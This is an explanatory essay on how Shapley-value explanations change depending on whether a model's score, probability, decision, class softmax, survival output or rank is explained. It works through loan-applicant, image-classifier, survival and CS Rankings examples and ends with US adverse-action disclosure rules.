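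The rule can also miss changes in ranking. In the earlier example with features X, Y and Z, X (+0.141) ranks ahead of Y (−0.102) in the exact values for the probability. Rescaling gives +0.089 and −0.098, the same as integrated gradients, so Y stays ahead of X, as it is for the score.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee discuss RevealCancel, a more accurate rule for sums followed by a nonlinear function. It separates the features that raise the sum from those that lower it, calculates exact Shapley values for the two groups as if each were one feature, and then divides each group's value among its members in proportion to how much each changes the sum. In the example, X gets +0.085 and Y gets −0.052. X now correctly ranks above Y, but both values are too small in magnitude. In a test on a simple function of four inputs, a refined version of RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than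 rescaling did.

Besides being fast, rescaling lets companies explain a combined prediction without sharing their models. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score and a fraud score bought from two other companies. An exact explanation in terms of the original data needs access to all three models, which the companies may refuse to share. With the rescale rule, the bank can explain its own model and pass the values for the two scores back to their suppliers, who divide them among their own features. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee nevertheless recommend the method mainly for debugging and for finding patterns worth investigating. They suggest that exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, which would seem to include loan refusals.

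TreeExplainer's probability option is therefore unsuitable for counting disagreements in a tree model, because it can remove them. Giving the model's probability function to KernelExplainer is slower but doesn't have this problem. SHAP's default number of model evaluations is 2,048 plus twice the number of features, which is enough to cover every feature subset when the model has eleven or fewer features.

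### Converting finished score values

Software can't recover the Shapley values for the probability from score values it has already averaged over the reference cases. Suppose the bank replaces its two reference borrowers with a single average borrower who earns 45,000 and has missed no payments. The applicant's Shapley values for the score are still −0.5 and −0.6, and the base value is still 2.1. But income's exact value for the probability changes from +0.121 to −0.073. No formula that uses only the score values, the base value and the applicant's score could give both answers.

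Passing each feature's score value through the S-shaped function doesn't give its contribution to the probability either. The function turns 0 into 0.5, so a feature with no effect would appear to add 50 percentage points, and every feature would appear to raise the probability. Applying the function to the sum of the base value and all the score values gives the right total probability, but not each feature's contribution to it.

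The remaining shortcut is to multiply all the score values by one common factor. Seldon derives such a factor by treating the S-shaped curve as a straight line near the expected output and using its slope there. The guide calls the result approximate, and warns that transforming an average and averaging transformed values give the same answer only for a linear function. Another possibility is to choose the factor that makes the results add up to the correct change in probability. For the bank's applicant, these methods compare as follows:

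| Method | Income | Missed payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values of the probability | +0.121 | −0.086 | +0.035 |
| Score values rescaled for each reference case | +0.128 | −0.092 | +0.035 |
| One factor: slope at the average score | −0.049 | −0.058 | −0.107 |
| One factor: chosen to match the total | +0.016 | +0.019 | +0.035 |

The slope at the average score is 0.097. Multiplying the score values by this positive number preserves their signs and ranking. If the bank used this method to check whether its score and probability explanations agreed, it would always find that they did, because the values labeled as probabilities would only be the score explanation in different units.

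Rescaling the score values to match the total change in probability works worse here. The score values add up to −1.1 and the probability changes by +0.035, so the factor is −0.032 and both signs flip. The missed payment then appears to raise the probability, although it lowers it in every comparison. When the two totals have the same sign, the factor is positive and this method hides disagreements, as using the slope does.

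Some packages offer a conversion to probabilities but give little detail about it. Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer module*, the documentation of an open-source explanation package, describes a "probability" option that approximately scales TreeExplainer's raw log-odds values to probabilities. To judge whether the result could reveal a sign disagreement, a user would need to know whether the scaling happens before or after averaging over the reference cases.

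### What to report with the numbers

To reproduce a Shapley explanation, readers need to know the explained output, the averaging scale, the reference cases, the algorithm and the software version. The units alone aren't enough, because "log-odds" can describe two different calculations and "probability" can describe either exact or rescaled values. Some charts don't show the units. DataRobot's feature-impact chart, for example, averages the absolute Shapley values and rescales them so that the top feature gets 100%, which makes a score chart and a probability chart look alike.

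Analysts should report how many reference cases they used, how they chose them, and whether the stand-in values were independent of the known features. SHAP recommends 100 to 1,000 random cases for TreeExplainer. For larger problems, its KernelExplainer documentation suggests a single reference case or a summary made by clustering. Using fewer cases saves time, but replacing the bank's two borrowers with their average changed the sign of income's contribution to the probability. SHAP may also use only a sample of the background data it receives, and it began logging a message about this in version 0.52.0, released in May 2026.

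The algorithm's settings can affect the ranking too. By default, KernelExplainer now selects ten features and gives the others zero. The values still add up to the full difference from the base value, so the ten selected features share the amount that would have gone to the others. If a model has more than ten features, it is better to turn this selection off before comparing rankings across outputs.

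That default dates from version 0.47.0, released in March 2025. The same version also changed how TreeExplainer chooses between background data and the stored figures, and SHAP's *Release notes* list a fix for logit errors in KernelExplainer. Version 0.47.1, released later that month, corrected wrong Shapley values for missing data in some tree models. The same code could therefore give different results before and after these releases.

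For the bank's applicant, a sufficient description would be: "We computed exact Shapley values of the probability of repayment using KernelExplainer in SHAP 0.52.0, with the identity link, all subsets evaluated and no feature selection. We averaged predictions as probabilities over two earlier borrowers and drew stand-in values independently of the known features."

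## Multiclass models, survival models and rankings

The bank's model has only two outcomes, so a single score determines the probability. A model that chooses among three or more classes computes a score for each class, and the probability of any one class depends on all the scores. Neural networks usually make the conversion with the softmax function:

probability of class c = e^(score of c) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

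Suppose classes A, B and C all have a score of 0 for a single reference case. The case being explained differs from it in one feature, which raises A's score by 1 and B's by 3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score, explained case | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability, reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability, explained case | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
| Shapley value for the score | +1 | +3 | 0 |
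| Shapley value for the probability | −0.219 | +0.510 | −0.291 |

The feature raises A's score but cuts A's probability by about two-thirds, because it raises B's score more. With two classes, an additive score and a single reference, sign disagreements cannot occur, because the probability always increases with the score. Here, A's probability is guaranteed to increase with A's score only if the other scores stay fixed.

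The three Shapley values for the probabilities always add up to zero, by the linearity axiom, because the probabilities add up to 1 for every input. Biccari and colleagues showed that each class needs its own explanation, but for probabilities the last explanation can be calculated from the others. Scores have no fixed sum, so one feature can raise all of them.

### Adding the same amount to every class score

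Adding the same amount to every class score, even an amount that depends on the input, multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, so the probabilities don't change. In the example, a second model might subtract 2 from all three scores whenever the feature has the explained case's value. The feature would then change the scores of A, B and C by −1, +1 and −2. Both models give the same probabilities for every input, but the feature's Shapley value for A's score is +1 in the first model and −1 in the second.

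Because Shapley values are linear, the shift adds its own Shapley values to the explanation of every class's score. A suitable shift can therefore give a feature any Shapley value. A two-class model avoids this problem if its score is the log-odds, because the log-odds is the difference between the two class scores and a common shift cancels.

In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) made the same argument about gradients, which measure how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. They pointed out that two training runs could produce networks with identical probabilities and very different score gradients. An input that raises every class score at the same rate has no effect on the probabilities, but its score gradient can be large.

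*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (Lerma and Lucas, 2024) demonstrates the problem with VGG19, an image classifier. Lerma and Lucas added a connection that multiplies the activity in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer by ten and adds the result to every class score. They then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that matter most for a chosen output, to locate a soccer ball. With the added connection, the heatmap for the score highlighted the top left corner of the image, while the heatmap for the probability stayed the same. Further training wouldn't remove the connection, since it doesn't change the probabilities or the training loss. Lerma and Lucas altered the network on purpose and showed only a few images, so their results don't establish how large such shifts are in ordinary networks.

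A constant shift leaves Shapley values unchanged, but it changes attributions that add up to the output itself. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model whose raw scores are around −100. Some methods would divide that arbitrary number among the input words.

### Heatmaps and rival classes

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, worked out exactly how score and probability heatmaps are related. Cai treats the positions in a coarse grid over the image as the players, and replaces the network's output with a straight-line approximation around the explained image. Under this approximation, Grad-CAM's heatmap at one particular layer consists of Shapley values. If H(c) is the heatmap for the score of class c and p(c) is its probability, then

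heatmap for the probability of c = p(c) × Σ over other classes k of p(k) × [H(c) − H(k)]

A common shift cancels in each difference, and so does the effect of any region that raises both scores equally. In one of Cai's images, the score heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlights a boxer dog, but the probability heatmap doesn't.

With two classes, the formula has only one difference, so the probability heatmap is the log-odds heatmap multiplied by a positive number, and the two must agree on signs and order of importance. The straight-line approximation therefore removes every kind of disagreement that a two-class model can have, and the disagreements that remain in Cai's images come from the rival classes.

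However, the whole probability heatmap fades when the network is almost certain, because p(k) is then close to zero for every rival class. Cai shows this with an image of an axolotl that the network recognizes with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The animal is visible in the score heatmap but not in the probability heatmap. Cai therefore explains the sum of the class score and the logarithm of the probability, which works on both images. But adding an amount t to every class score also adds t to this sum, so Lerma and Lucas's altered network could still distort the heatmap.

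The log-odds of one class against all the others combined avoid both problems. Their heatmap is a weighted average of the same differences, with weights p(k)/(1 − p(c)) that add up to 1 however confident the network is. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* explains this output for questions with more than two possible answers.

For the example with three classes, the choices compare as follows:

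| Explained output | Shapley value of the feature |
|---|---|
| A's score | +1 |
| A's score minus the average of the three scores | −0.33 |
| A's score minus C's | +1 |
| A's score minus B's | −2 |
| Log-odds of A against B and C combined | −1.36 |
| Logarithm of A's probability | −1.07 |
| A's probability | −0.219 |

A common shift in the class scores can change only the first row. The other rows still differ in sign because they compare A with different rivals, and a feature can favor A over C while favoring B over A. Here, the feature's value for A's score minus the average score has the same sign as its value for A's probability, but that isn't guaranteed. If there were ten classes and the feature changed only the scores of A and B, its value for A's score minus the average would be +0.6, although A's probability would fall from 0.100 to 0.088.

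The Shapley explanation of a class's log-odds against all rivals can also disagree with that of its probability, even with a single reference and additive class scores. This can happen because the log-odds against several rivals are not additive. Suppose the scores of classes A, B and C start at 0, feature X raises A's score by 1 and B's by 2, and feature Y raises C's by 5. If X enters first, it lowers A's log-odds by 0.43. If it enters second, C is already the main rival, so the boost to B hardly matters and X raises A's log-odds by 0.96. X's Shapley value for the log-odds is the average of these changes, +0.26. The corresponding changes in A's probability are −0.089 and +0.010, which average −0.04.

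### What studies of language models explain

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) it could produce next. Its attributions can depend heavily on which output is explained. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens of a prompt by their influence on the score, log-probability and probability of the same generated token. The rank correlations, where 1 means identical order, were 0.57 between score and log-probability, 0.62 between score and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. These attributions come from gradients and aren't Shapley values. The 0.47 is surprising because, at any one input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability times a positive number, so both should rank the tokens identically. The difference presumably comes from combining gradients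 at several inputs, or from numerical error.

Shapley studies of these models have explained quite different outputs. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, explained the raw score of each answer letter in multiple-choice questions about videos. They tested six models on 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets and measured the shares of the total absolute contribution that came from the video, the question and the answer options. In five of the six models, the video contributed less than an equal share.

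Because Pollard and Wray explained raw scores, a shift common to all the answers could account for part of this result. Wording that makes a model more likely to reply with a letter might raise the scores of all the letters together, which would count as a large contribution from the text even though it wouldn't favor any answer. They could check this without running the models again, because they calculated Shapley values for every answer option. By linearity, subtracting one option's values from another's explains the difference between the two scores. *TRACE* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about audio recordings, directly explains the difference between the scores for a positive and a negative answer.

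Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, wanted to know when a model that accepts images ignores them, for example by calling a banana yellow whatever color it is in the picture. They explained how close the model's answer is to the one it would give from the text alone. Their value function is

v(S) = D(nothing known) − D(S known)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, from the text-only answer to the model's current one. A positive Shapley value means that part of the input moves the model toward its text-only answer, which may be right or wrong. These signs can't be compared with Pollard and Wray's, where a positive value supports a particular letter. D uses only probabilities, so a common shift in the scores has no effect on it.

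This unusual output seems well suited to their question. They combined the Shapley values into a measure of bias. The measure rises when text moves the output toward the text-only answer and falls when image content moves it away. Across nine models, accuracy on a test of this bias was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest measured bias and 15% in the tenth with the highest.

### Survival models

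Survival models predict how long it will take for an event, such as death or a loan default, to happen. One of their outputs is the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at a given time among those who have not yet had it. Another is the survival probability, the chance that the event has not happened by that time:

survival probability at time t = e^(−total hazard up to t)

A feature that raises the hazard lowers survival, so its Shapley values for the two outputs usually have opposite signs. This happens only because the outputs point in opposite directions, as the probabilities of default and repayment do. More interesting differences remain after reversing the signs of one output's Shapley values.

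The most common survival model, the Cox model, is additive in the logarithm of the hazard. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model, with independent features, has interactions on the hazard and survival scales despite having none on the log-hazard scale. For example, suppose a patient's hazard is 0.1 per year without any risk factors, and each of two risk factors doubles it. Either factor adds 0.1 to the hazard when it is the only one present and 0.2 when the other is also present, but it adds log 2 to the log-hazard in both cases.

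| Output | No risk factors | One | Both | First adds | Second adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-hazard | −2.30 | −1.61 | −0.92 | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| Hazard per year | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Survival to 1 year | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.670 | −0.086 | −0.148 |
| Survival to 10 years | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 | −0.233 | −0.117 |

The second risk factor lowers one-year survival more than the first does, but it lowers ten-year survival less, because a patient with one risk factor is already unlikely to survive ten years. The interaction therefore changes sign over time, even though each risk factor doubles the hazard at every moment.

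Ordinary Shapley values don't show interactions separately, because they split the effect of each one among the features involved. Langbein and colleagues adapted an extension that gives each pair of features its own value at each point in time. They tested it on ten made-up formulas with three features. In the simplest, which was additive in log-hazard, the exact pair values were nonzero on the hazard and survival scales, as the theorem predicts.

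Langbein and colleagues conclude that only the log-hazard scale shows the true structure without artifacts. This is right for their simulations because they wrote the formulas in log-hazard. If two risk factors each added a fixed amount to the hazard instead, they would interact on the log-hazard scale but not on the hazard scale.

A feature's Shapley value can also have different signs on different scales when there are several reference cases. The next table shows this for a patient with a hazard of 0.15 per year, using one low-risk and one high-risk reference patient and a single feature that accounts for all the differences.

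| Output | Patient | Low-risk reference | High-risk reference | Average reference | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-hazard | −1.90 | −4.61 | −0.92 | −2.76 | +0.86 |
| Hazard per year | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.205 | −0.055 |
| Survival to 1 year | 0.861 | 0.990 | 0.670 | 0.830 | +0.031 |
| Survival to 10 years | 0.223 | 0.905 | 0.018 | 0.462 | −0.238 |

The feature counts against the patient in the log-hazard and ten-year survival, but in the patient's favor in the hazard and one-year survival. The high-risk reference patient's hazard is by far the largest and largely determines the average hazard. At ten years, however, the patient's chance of survival is only 0.205 higher than the high-risk patient's and 0.682 lower than the low-risk patient's. The sign of the explanation can therefore change with the date chosen for reporting survival.

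In real data, it is hard to separate interactions that a model has learned from those that come from the output scale. Langbein and colleagues explained a model that predicts survival for 77 patients with uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. A small tumor diameter and a low rate of cell division each improved predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The researchers suggest that the two features are partly redundant in the model. Two protective features can also have a negative interaction simply because survival can't exceed 1. In the first table, halving the hazard from 0.4 to 0.2 adds 0.148 to one-year survival, while halving it again adds only 0.086. Explaining the same model in log-hazard would help to separate the two possibilities.

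They also explained a neural network's prediction for one breast cancer patient at 4.24 years, using two outputs, the probability of surviving that long and the probability of dying at that time. The effects had opposite signs, as they expected, and the interactions partly differed, especially among the parts of the tissue images. These two outputs don't always give opposite signs. For example, if the hazard is constant, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 per year lowers both the chance of surviving ten years and the chance of dying in the tenth year, because most patients with the higher hazard die earlier.

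### Explaining a position in a ranking

Universities, employers and lenders often rank candidates by a score and care more about the position than the score. In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values for three outputs of such a ranking: a candidate's score, the candidate's rank, and whether the candidate is in the top k. They call each explained output a "quantity of interest". In a longer version of the paper, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) note that the term comes from Quantitative Input Influence, a framework that Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick published in 2016.

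A candidate's expected rank when only some features are known is found by filling in the missing features with another candidate's values, calculating the new score and seeing where it would fall among the remaining candidates. The sign is reversed so that a positive Shapley value means a better position.

A candidate's rank is 1 plus the number of competitors with higher scores. Each competitor's score therefore works like a cutoff, and by linearity a feature's Shapley value for the rank is the sum of its values for these yes-or-no comparisons. The score can also be written as a sum over cutoffs, but those are evenly spaced, while the cutoffs for the rank are at the competitors' scores. A small change in score can move a candidate many places where many competitors have similar scores, and a competitor far ahead of everyone else still accounts for only one place.

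The main example in *ShaRP* is CS Rankings, which ranks 189 US computer science departments by their publications in AI, Systems, Theory and Interdisciplinary research. The score is roughly a weighted geometric mean of the publication counts, with weights of 12 for Systems, 7 for Interdisciplinary, 5 for AI and 3 for Theory.

Texas A&M is 34th, with a score of 3.941 against an average of 2.722. Interdisciplinary research contributes most to its score, followed by AI and Systems, while Theory lowers it. For the rank, Systems is the most important area:

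| Area | Places gained |
|---|---|
| Systems | 20.78 |
| AI | 19.52 |
| Interdisciplinary | 18.71 |
| Theory | 1.95 |

These add up to 60.96 places, which moves Texas A&M from the middle of the list to 34th. Three of the six pairs of areas are in the opposite order for the score. However, only about two places separate the first three areas, so the change at the top is narrow.

More publications in an area never lower a department's score or worsen its rank, so Theory's contributions to the two can't disagree in sign when Texas A&M is compared with a single department. The disagreement must come from averaging over all departments. Texas A&M presumably has more Theory publications than many departments and far fewer than some. The departments far ahead in Theory can pull its average contribution to the score below zero, but they have less influence on its average contribution to the rank.

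Pliatsika and colleagues advise Texas A&M to invest in Interdisciplinary research and AI to improve its score, and in Systems to improve its rank. They reason correctly that a change in score affects the rank only if it is large enough for the department to overtake the next one, but this doesn't justify different investments for score and rank. A higher score never gives a worse rank, so the investment that raises the score most will also do at least as well as any other for the rank. The Shapley values compare the department's current publications with those of other departments, and don't estimate what additional papers would achieve.

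### Outliers and the top of the list

A few departments score so high that over 70% of the 189 are below the average score. Pliatsika and colleagues note that for many of these below-average departments, most or all areas have negative Shapley values for the score. The rank has no such outliers, since about half the departments are always in the better half of the list.

At most 56 departments can be above the average score, so those from 57th to 94th place, a fifth of the list, are below average on the score and above average on the rank. By efficiency, each of these departments' Shapley values add up to a negative number for the score and a positive one for the rank. This doesn't prove that any particular area's value changes sign, because if an explanation has both positive and negative values, its total can change sign when only their sizes change. But a department in this range could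 easily read its score explanation as a list of weaknesses, although it outranks most of its competitors.

Lower in the ranking, many departments have nearly equal scores, and their areas all make small, similar contributions to the score. The areas' contributions to the rank are easier to tell apart, because even small differences in score change a department's rank by several places.

A department is in the top 10% if its score clears a cutoff that moves with its competitors' scores. Systems matters most for getting a department into this group. The paper's text ranks AI second, but a figure caption ranks Interdisciplinary second. Theory also contributes noticeably, which it doesn't in the explanation of the score.

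In the longer version's simulated data with two equally weighted features, both features had positive values for this output among candidates in the top 10%. From there down to about the 70% mark, either feature's value could be positive or negative. This fits the earlier example of the rejected applicant whose above-average feature got a negative value for the decision. In other simulations by Pliatsika and colleagues, more variable features had more influence on the rank than their weights suggested, much as Kumar and Chandran found for the probability and the decision.

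Pliatsika and colleagues also explain why one candidate is ahead of another, by using the second candidate as the only reference. Georgia Tech is 5th and Stanford 6th, although Stanford has higher publication counts in three of the four areas:

| Area | Georgia Tech | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Interdisciplinary | 10.2 | 11.5 |
| AI | 28.5 | 36.7 |
| Theory | 6.9 | 13.3 |

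Georgia Tech's lead in Systems outweighs the rest because Systems has the largest weight in the formula. Putting the counts into the formula gives scores of about 10.5 and 10.4.

Pliatsika and colleagues tested whether rank explanations help people by asking 13 participants 22 questions each about CS Rankings. The seven who were given explanations of the rank answered 73% correctly, and the six who were given explanations of the score answered 67%. That difference is little more than one question per person and could easily be chance with so few participants. The questions were also about why departments had their ranks, which favored the rank group. Some people in the score group said they couldn't judge whether a gap such as 1.05 against 1.08 was important, which a score explanation doesn't show.

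## Which output should be explained

Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output you use. A bank should explain the decision if it uses a model to accept or reject applications, or the probability if it uses the model to estimate the probability of default. They didn't test whether this makes explanations more useful to the people who receive them.

The rule would rarely select the log-odds score, since banks usually compute it only to get the other two outputs. But the score has some advantages.

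### The score

In a logistic regression, a feature's contribution to the log-odds score doesn't depend on the applicant's other features. Models with interactions lose some of this simplicity, but many are still simpler in log-odds than in probabilities.

Score explanations also stay the same when the overall default rate changes. Suppose a recession lowers every borrower's log-odds of repayment by 1.5, and the bank updates its model by subtracting 1.5 from every score. The constant cancels, so income's Shapley value for the applicant's score is still −0.5. Its Shapley value for the probability goes from +0.12 to −0.07, although the incomes of the applicant and the reference borrowers haven't changed.

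Log-odds are also the natural scale for evidence. Suppose a good reference from an employer is three times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default, whatever else the bank knows about them. By Bayes' rule, it adds log 3, or 1.1, to anyone's log-odds. That raises a probability of repayment from 50% to 75%, or from 98% to 99.3%. The second change looks tiny as a probability, but it cuts the risk of default by almost two-thirds. A score explanation gives both changes the same size, so it doesn't shrink as the probability approaches 0 or 1. (The score measures evidence accurately only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and the order of averaging and converting to log-odds matters too.)

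The same property can make an explanation of the score misleading about practical importance. Suppose the bank would lose 2,000 if the borrower defaulted. Raising the score from 5 to 8 lowers the expected loss by about 13. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the expected loss by 462, although the change in score is a third as large.

Another objection is that few people understand log-odds. The bank could convert each contribution into a multiplier for the odds of repayment. The base value of 2.1 corresponds to odds of about 8.2 to 1. Income multiplies them by 0.61 and the missed payment by 0.55, which gives the applicant's odds of 2.7 to 1. But readers could easily mistake odds for probabilities. These odds fall by two-thirds, while the probability of repayment falls only from 89% to 73%.

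User studies are needed to determine which format people understand best. The small study by Pliatsika and colleagues doesn't show this, because it compared score explanations with rank explanations. A better test would be to explain the same cases in log-odds, odds and probabilities, and ask participants to predict how the output would change if one feature changed.

### The probability

The probability is the right output for calculating expected losses, because an expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the amount at stake. Multiplying the Shapley values by the same amount gives contributions in money. For the bank's applicant, with 2,000 at stake, they are:

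| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Average over the reference borrowers | 609 |
| Contribution of income | −242 |
| Contribution of the missed payment | +171 |
| Applicant | 538 |

The bank can add these contributions across all its loans to see how much each feature raises or lowers its total expected loss. It can't do this with score contributions, because the sum of many borrowers' log-odds doesn't determine how many will default.

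Pricing is less straightforward, because a break-even interest rate isn't proportional to the probability of default. Ignoring other costs, the bank breaks even when the interest from borrowers who repay covers the losses on those who don't. If p is the probability of default and a default costs 20% of the loan, the rate is

rate = 0.2 × p / (1 − p)

This gives the applicant a rate of 7.4%, compared with an average of 15.0% for the two reference borrowers. For the rate, income has a Shapley value of −15.5 percentage points and the missed payment has a value of +7.8. Income is therefore about twice as important as the missed payment for the rate, but only 1.4 times as important for the probability. A bank that wants to explain an interest rate should compute Shapley values for the rate rather than for the probability.

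The main objection to probability explanations is that they depend on how much the features vary among the reference cases. If a lender began to attract applicants with more varied incomes, it might have to tell an applicant that their income now helps instead of hurts, even if the average income hadn't changed. This reversal is correct for explaining expected losses, since a varied group of borrowers and a group of identical average borrowers can have different default rates. But it is much harder to justify to an applicant who asks whether the bank considered their income good or bad.

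### The decision

The decision matters more to an applicant than the score or the probability. An explanation of the decision leaves out differences that couldn't have affected the result, such as how far an accepted applicant is above the cutoff.

An explanation of the decision is unstable near the cutoff, where with n features every Shapley value can jump by 1/n. The decision itself is just as unstable there, so an accurate explanation arguably should be too. But a decision explanation also doesn't show how close the case was, and applicants near the cutoff have the most to gain from knowing.

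### Matching the explanation to the question

A bank that follows Kumar and Chandran's rule may need several conflicting explanations of the same model, and would have to track which explanation applies to which use.

A more serious problem is that people may ask questions that have little to do with how the bank uses the output. A developer looking for errors in a model that only accepts or refuses applicants would learn little from decision explanations that are all zero, and more from explanations of the score. An applicant may want to know what to change. When the applicant is compared with the borrower who earns 70,000, income contributes −3 to the score and the missed payment only −0.6. But none of the Shapley values in these explanations show that either about 1,000 more in income or a record without the missed payment would be enough for approval.

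It therefore seems better to start from the question:

| Question | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| Which features make the model rate this applicant as riskier than others? | Shapley values of the score |
| How much does each feature add to the expected loss? | Shapley values of the probability, times the amount at stake |
| Why is the interest rate so high? | Shapley values of the rate |
| Which features account for the difference in decisions between this applicant and others? | Shapley values of the decision |
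| What could the applicant change? | The smallest realistic change that would reverse the decision |

(Choosing the output before seeing any results also makes it harder to pick the most convenient explanation.)

### What US lenders must disclose

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants either the specific principal reasons for the refusal or that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

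Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't omit a principal reason. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

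The notice therefore needs no numbers, and applicants never have to interpret log-odds. The choice of output matters only if it changes the list of reasons. That list includes only factors that counted against the applicant, so it may stay the same even when the outputs rank features differently by absolute value. The next table shows the reasons the bank's applicant would receive under each output, with the two earlier borrowers as reference cases.

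| Explained output | Income | Missed payment | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.5 | −0.6 | Missed payment, income |
| Probability | +0.12 | −0.09 | Missed payment |
| Decision, cutoff 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 | Missed payment |
| Decision, cutoff 0.90 | −0.5 | 0 | Income |

Income is the most important feature for the probability, but it helps the applicant, so the missed payment is still the leading reason against them. At a cutoff of 0.90, however, an explanation of the decision would leave out the missed payment, even though it is the leading reason for the score.

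The CFPB's interpretation allows more than one method of choosing reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar.

For an additive score, both examples rank factors by their Shapley values. How far an applicant falls below the chosen group's average on a factor is that factor's Shapley value for the score, with the group as reference cases. Regulation B doesn't specify which output to explain, but the examples therefore fit the score best. A lender that explained the decision at the 0.90 cutoff would arguably struggle to show that its results were substantially similar.

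### Comparing a refused applicant with an accepted one

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) propose a method for choosing the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. They compare the refused applicant with a single reference that the lender would accept, and divide the difference in log-odds of default among the features. They prefer log-odds because lenders usually fit models on that scale and the models are likely to be simpler there. They add that the method also works with probabilities, so they prefer log-odds for convenience, not because of any claim about what applicants need.

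Lenders often use very good values of every feature as the reference, but Nair and colleagues consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. Another option they discuss is the nearest point at which the lender would accept the applicant, which would show the smallest change needed. However, that point differs between applicants and depends on an estimated boundary. A lender could also restrict the search to features that the applicant can change more easily.

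The test used simulated data for 50,000 credit-card customers, with ten features each. A neural network was trained to predict default, with constraints that prevented it from, for example, lowering the predicted risk when someone had more overdue accounts. The lender refuses anyone with a default probability above 25%, and the reference has a probability of 1.6%. Because some features were closely related, they were combined into five groups.

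The next table shows each group's share of the total difference for two refused applicants. The score column contains the published results. The other two columns are approximations, calculated as if the groups' effects added up exactly in log-odds.

| Applicant and feature group | Score | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First applicant (29% default probability)** | | | |
| Age of credit history | 59% | 57% | 50% |
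| Recent credit inquiries | 36% | 38% | 50% |
| **Second applicant (86% default probability)** | | | |
| Overdue accounts | 76% | 80% | 100% |
| Age of credit history | 30% | 24% | 0% |

(The remaining groups make up the difference from 100%. The second applicant's balances lowered the risk, so the two shares shown for the score add up to more than 100%.)

Switching from log-odds to probabilities barely changes the explanations here, which is typical of comparisons with a single reference when the main features all raise the risk. Switching to the decision changes them more. The first applicant's short credit history and recent inquiries were both necessary for the refusal, so they get equal shares. The second applicant's overdue accounts would have led to a refusal even with a long credit history, so the decision explanation would not list credit history as a reason, although the score explanation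 would.

Either answer is defensible for the second applicant. The lender scored credit history, and it made the score worse. But if the applicant paid off the overdue accounts, the model would approve the application with the same credit history.

Nair and colleagues also argue that predicted default risk should vary continuously with continuous features. If a model assigns the same risk to everyone in a range and jumps at its edge, two nearly identical applicants can get very different predictions, and they argue that a lender can't reasonably explain the difference. The same objection applies to explaining the decision, since every cutoff creates such a jump.

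### How the comparison group changes the reason

After choosing which score to explain, a lender must still choose the reference cases. Suppose the bank compares its applicant with someone who narrowly passed, with a score of 1.2. Compared with one such person, who earns 36,000 and has missed no payments, the applicant's income contributes +0.4 and the missed payment −0.6, so the missed payment is the only reason for the lower score. Compared with another, who earns 48,000 and has missed two payments, income contributes −0.8 and the missed payment +0.6, so income is the only reason.

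In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this kind of choice matters. They simulated credit records, trained gradient-boosted trees to predict default, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five simulations, they explained the log-odds of default for 400 refused applicants, comparing each with 50 reference applicants who had narrowly passed. They chose the reference applicants at random in one version, and in the other chose those most similar to the refused applicant, measured by how often the trees sorted both into the same final group.

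The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. The most common change, for 11%, was from delinquency (late payments) to revolving credit, which covers credit cards and other accounts that people can borrow from repeatedly. The opposite change occurred for 5%.

The paper describes one applicant in detail, who had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available revolving credit:

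| | Random references | Similar references |
|---|---|---|
| References with an account at least 30 days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| References' average use of revolving credit | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of delinquency | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total difference in log-odds of default | 1.76 | 1.75 |

All the similar references had late payments too, so delinquency distinguished the applicant less. But they used much less of their available credit, so revolving credit became the leading reason. The sign of its attribution also changed, although the model, the applicant and the explained output stayed the same. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large, so the 32% is a better guide to how much the comparison group matters.

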